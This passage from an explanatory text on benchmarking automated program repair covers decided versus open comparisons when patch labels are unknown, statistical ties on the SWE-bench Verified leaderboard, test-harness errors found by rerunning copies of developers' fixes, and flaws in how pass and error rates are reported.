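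### Comparing two systems when some labels are unknown

Uncertain cases can also affect which of two systems appears better. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, calculates the smallest and largest difference in success rates that the unknown labels allow. If this range excludes zero, the comparison is decided, and otherwise it is open. In the paper's example, systems A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

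| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | The same patch as B's | The same patch as A's |
| 3 | Patch a, unknown | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Patch b, unknown |

Let a and b equal 1 if the patch of that name is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Bug 2 adds the same amount to both scores, so A's lead is

(1 + a − b) / 4.

A's lead is 0 if a is wrong and b is correct, and 50 percentage points if a is correct and b is wrong. Because the lead could be zero, the comparison is undecided. The evaluator should test b first, because showing that b is wrong would settle the comparison, with A ahead by at least 25 points. Showing that a is wrong would still leave a range of 0 to 25 points.

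Without bug 1, no amount of testing could show that either system is ahead. A's lead would be (a − b)/3, which runs from −33 to 33 points, and tests can only show that patches are wrong. If tests showed only b to be wrong, A might lead or the systems might be tied, and if they showed both to be wrong, the systems would be tied. The same is true of any comparison that would be a tie if every unknown patch were wrong, because each new test failure can only move the range towards that tie. Showing that one system is ahead therefore takes evidence that a patch is correct, such as a review or a proof that it matches the reference patch.

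Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 Java bugs, from an archive released with the repair model RepairLLaMA. Each of the 16 comparisons was between a learned rule for choosing the best candidate for each bug and a different rule. Existing labels were enough to settle 12 of them. The four closest remained undecided because of unlabelled candidates, which made up only 3.9% of the total. Treating every unlabelled patch as wrong, a common convention, would have given the learned rule three unsupported wins and a tie.

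More evidence later decided all four comparisons in the learned rule's favour, but less securely than the original 12. Two wrong labels would be enough to reopen two of the four, whereas reopening any of the original 12 would take at least 29. One of the four would have been a tie if every unknown patch were wrong, and 34.7 hours of computing time spent on tests could not decide it. Rerunning copies of the developers' fixes decided it in 0.8 hours by showing that some patches recorded as failures were correct. An evaluator can work out in advance which comparisons a set of tests might decide. Before one further round of testing, Nafis published predictions for eight comparisons, and all eight were correct.

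Even a conclusive comparison applies only to the bugs in the set. On two other benchmarks, the learned rule lost to the simple rule of choosing the most common patch. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined how far chance could explain the order of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. A clear winner needed a lead of at least two percentage points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. Only five of the 45 pairs had a clear winner, and none did after correcting for the number of comparisons. Two of the leading entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), the top entries all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. The paper recommends publishing tiers instead of exact ranks.

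### Checking the harness with copies of the fix

Language models often reproduce a developer's fix exactly, and Nafis uses these copies to find errors in recorded test results. If the whole fix lies within the method the model rewrote, a copy should pass the tests, so a recorded failure suggests a fault in the harness.

On 51 bugs where both models had produced copies of the fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Most of the failures recorded for GPT-4's copies were compilation errors. Nafis reran 80 copies archived as failures, including some that differed from the fix only in local names or annotations. Of the 71 that gave a clear result, 68 passed, so the harness had made GPT-4 look worse than it was.

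Nafis also reran a random sample of 160 other failures from the five model configurations with the highest failure rates for copies. Of the 152 with a clear result, 147 failed again, so the errors found among failed copies don't imply that most of GPT-4's other failures were errors too. Before publishing a comparison, an evaluator can count failed copies using only the patches, the recorded results and the reference patches, and then rerun the suspicious failures.

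### Faults to look for in a reported rate

Excluding timeouts can raise the pass rate without any patch getting better. If 70 of 100 patches pass, 20 fail and 10 time out, the pass rate is 70%, but it rises to 78% if the evaluator excludes the timeouts. Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to say how they handle timeouts in the denominator and to give the counts.

How evaluators treat uncertain cases can matter even more. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues examined by hand, 51 were uncertain. The share of incorrect patches is 29% if the uncertain ones count as correct, 85% if an evaluator drops them and 95% if they count as incorrect. Publishing the counts of correct, incorrect and uncertain patches lets readers see how much the rate depends on this choice.

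A patch may also have been labelled without anyone reviewing it. Nafis found 79 such labels among the 169 RepairLLaMA patches that Williams and colleagues used to test automatic graders. Once reviewers had found a correct patch for a bug, they marked its remaining patches as wrong without checking them. If those 79 labels are treated as unknown, every comparison between the five graders becomes inconclusive, and the error rates for LLM4PatchCorrect and Invalidator on these patches become less certain. Inspecting patches at random still does at least as well as every grader on most of the bugs with a correct patch, so the study's main finding holds.

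Rates may not be comparable if their denominators include different kinds of patches. Generated tests exposed 51 of 189 patches (27%) as wrong in Le and colleagues' study and 274 of 381 (72%) in Ye and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had labelled all 381 patches wrong, whereas the 189 included correct ones.

Meta's report on RADAR has a similar problem. It divides reversals by the number of changes reviewed, although only merged changes can be reversed. If all the reversals involved changes that RADAR merged, the rate per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. In the same report, Adams and colleagues write that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%, but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. They may have divided the saving by the new time instead of the old one.
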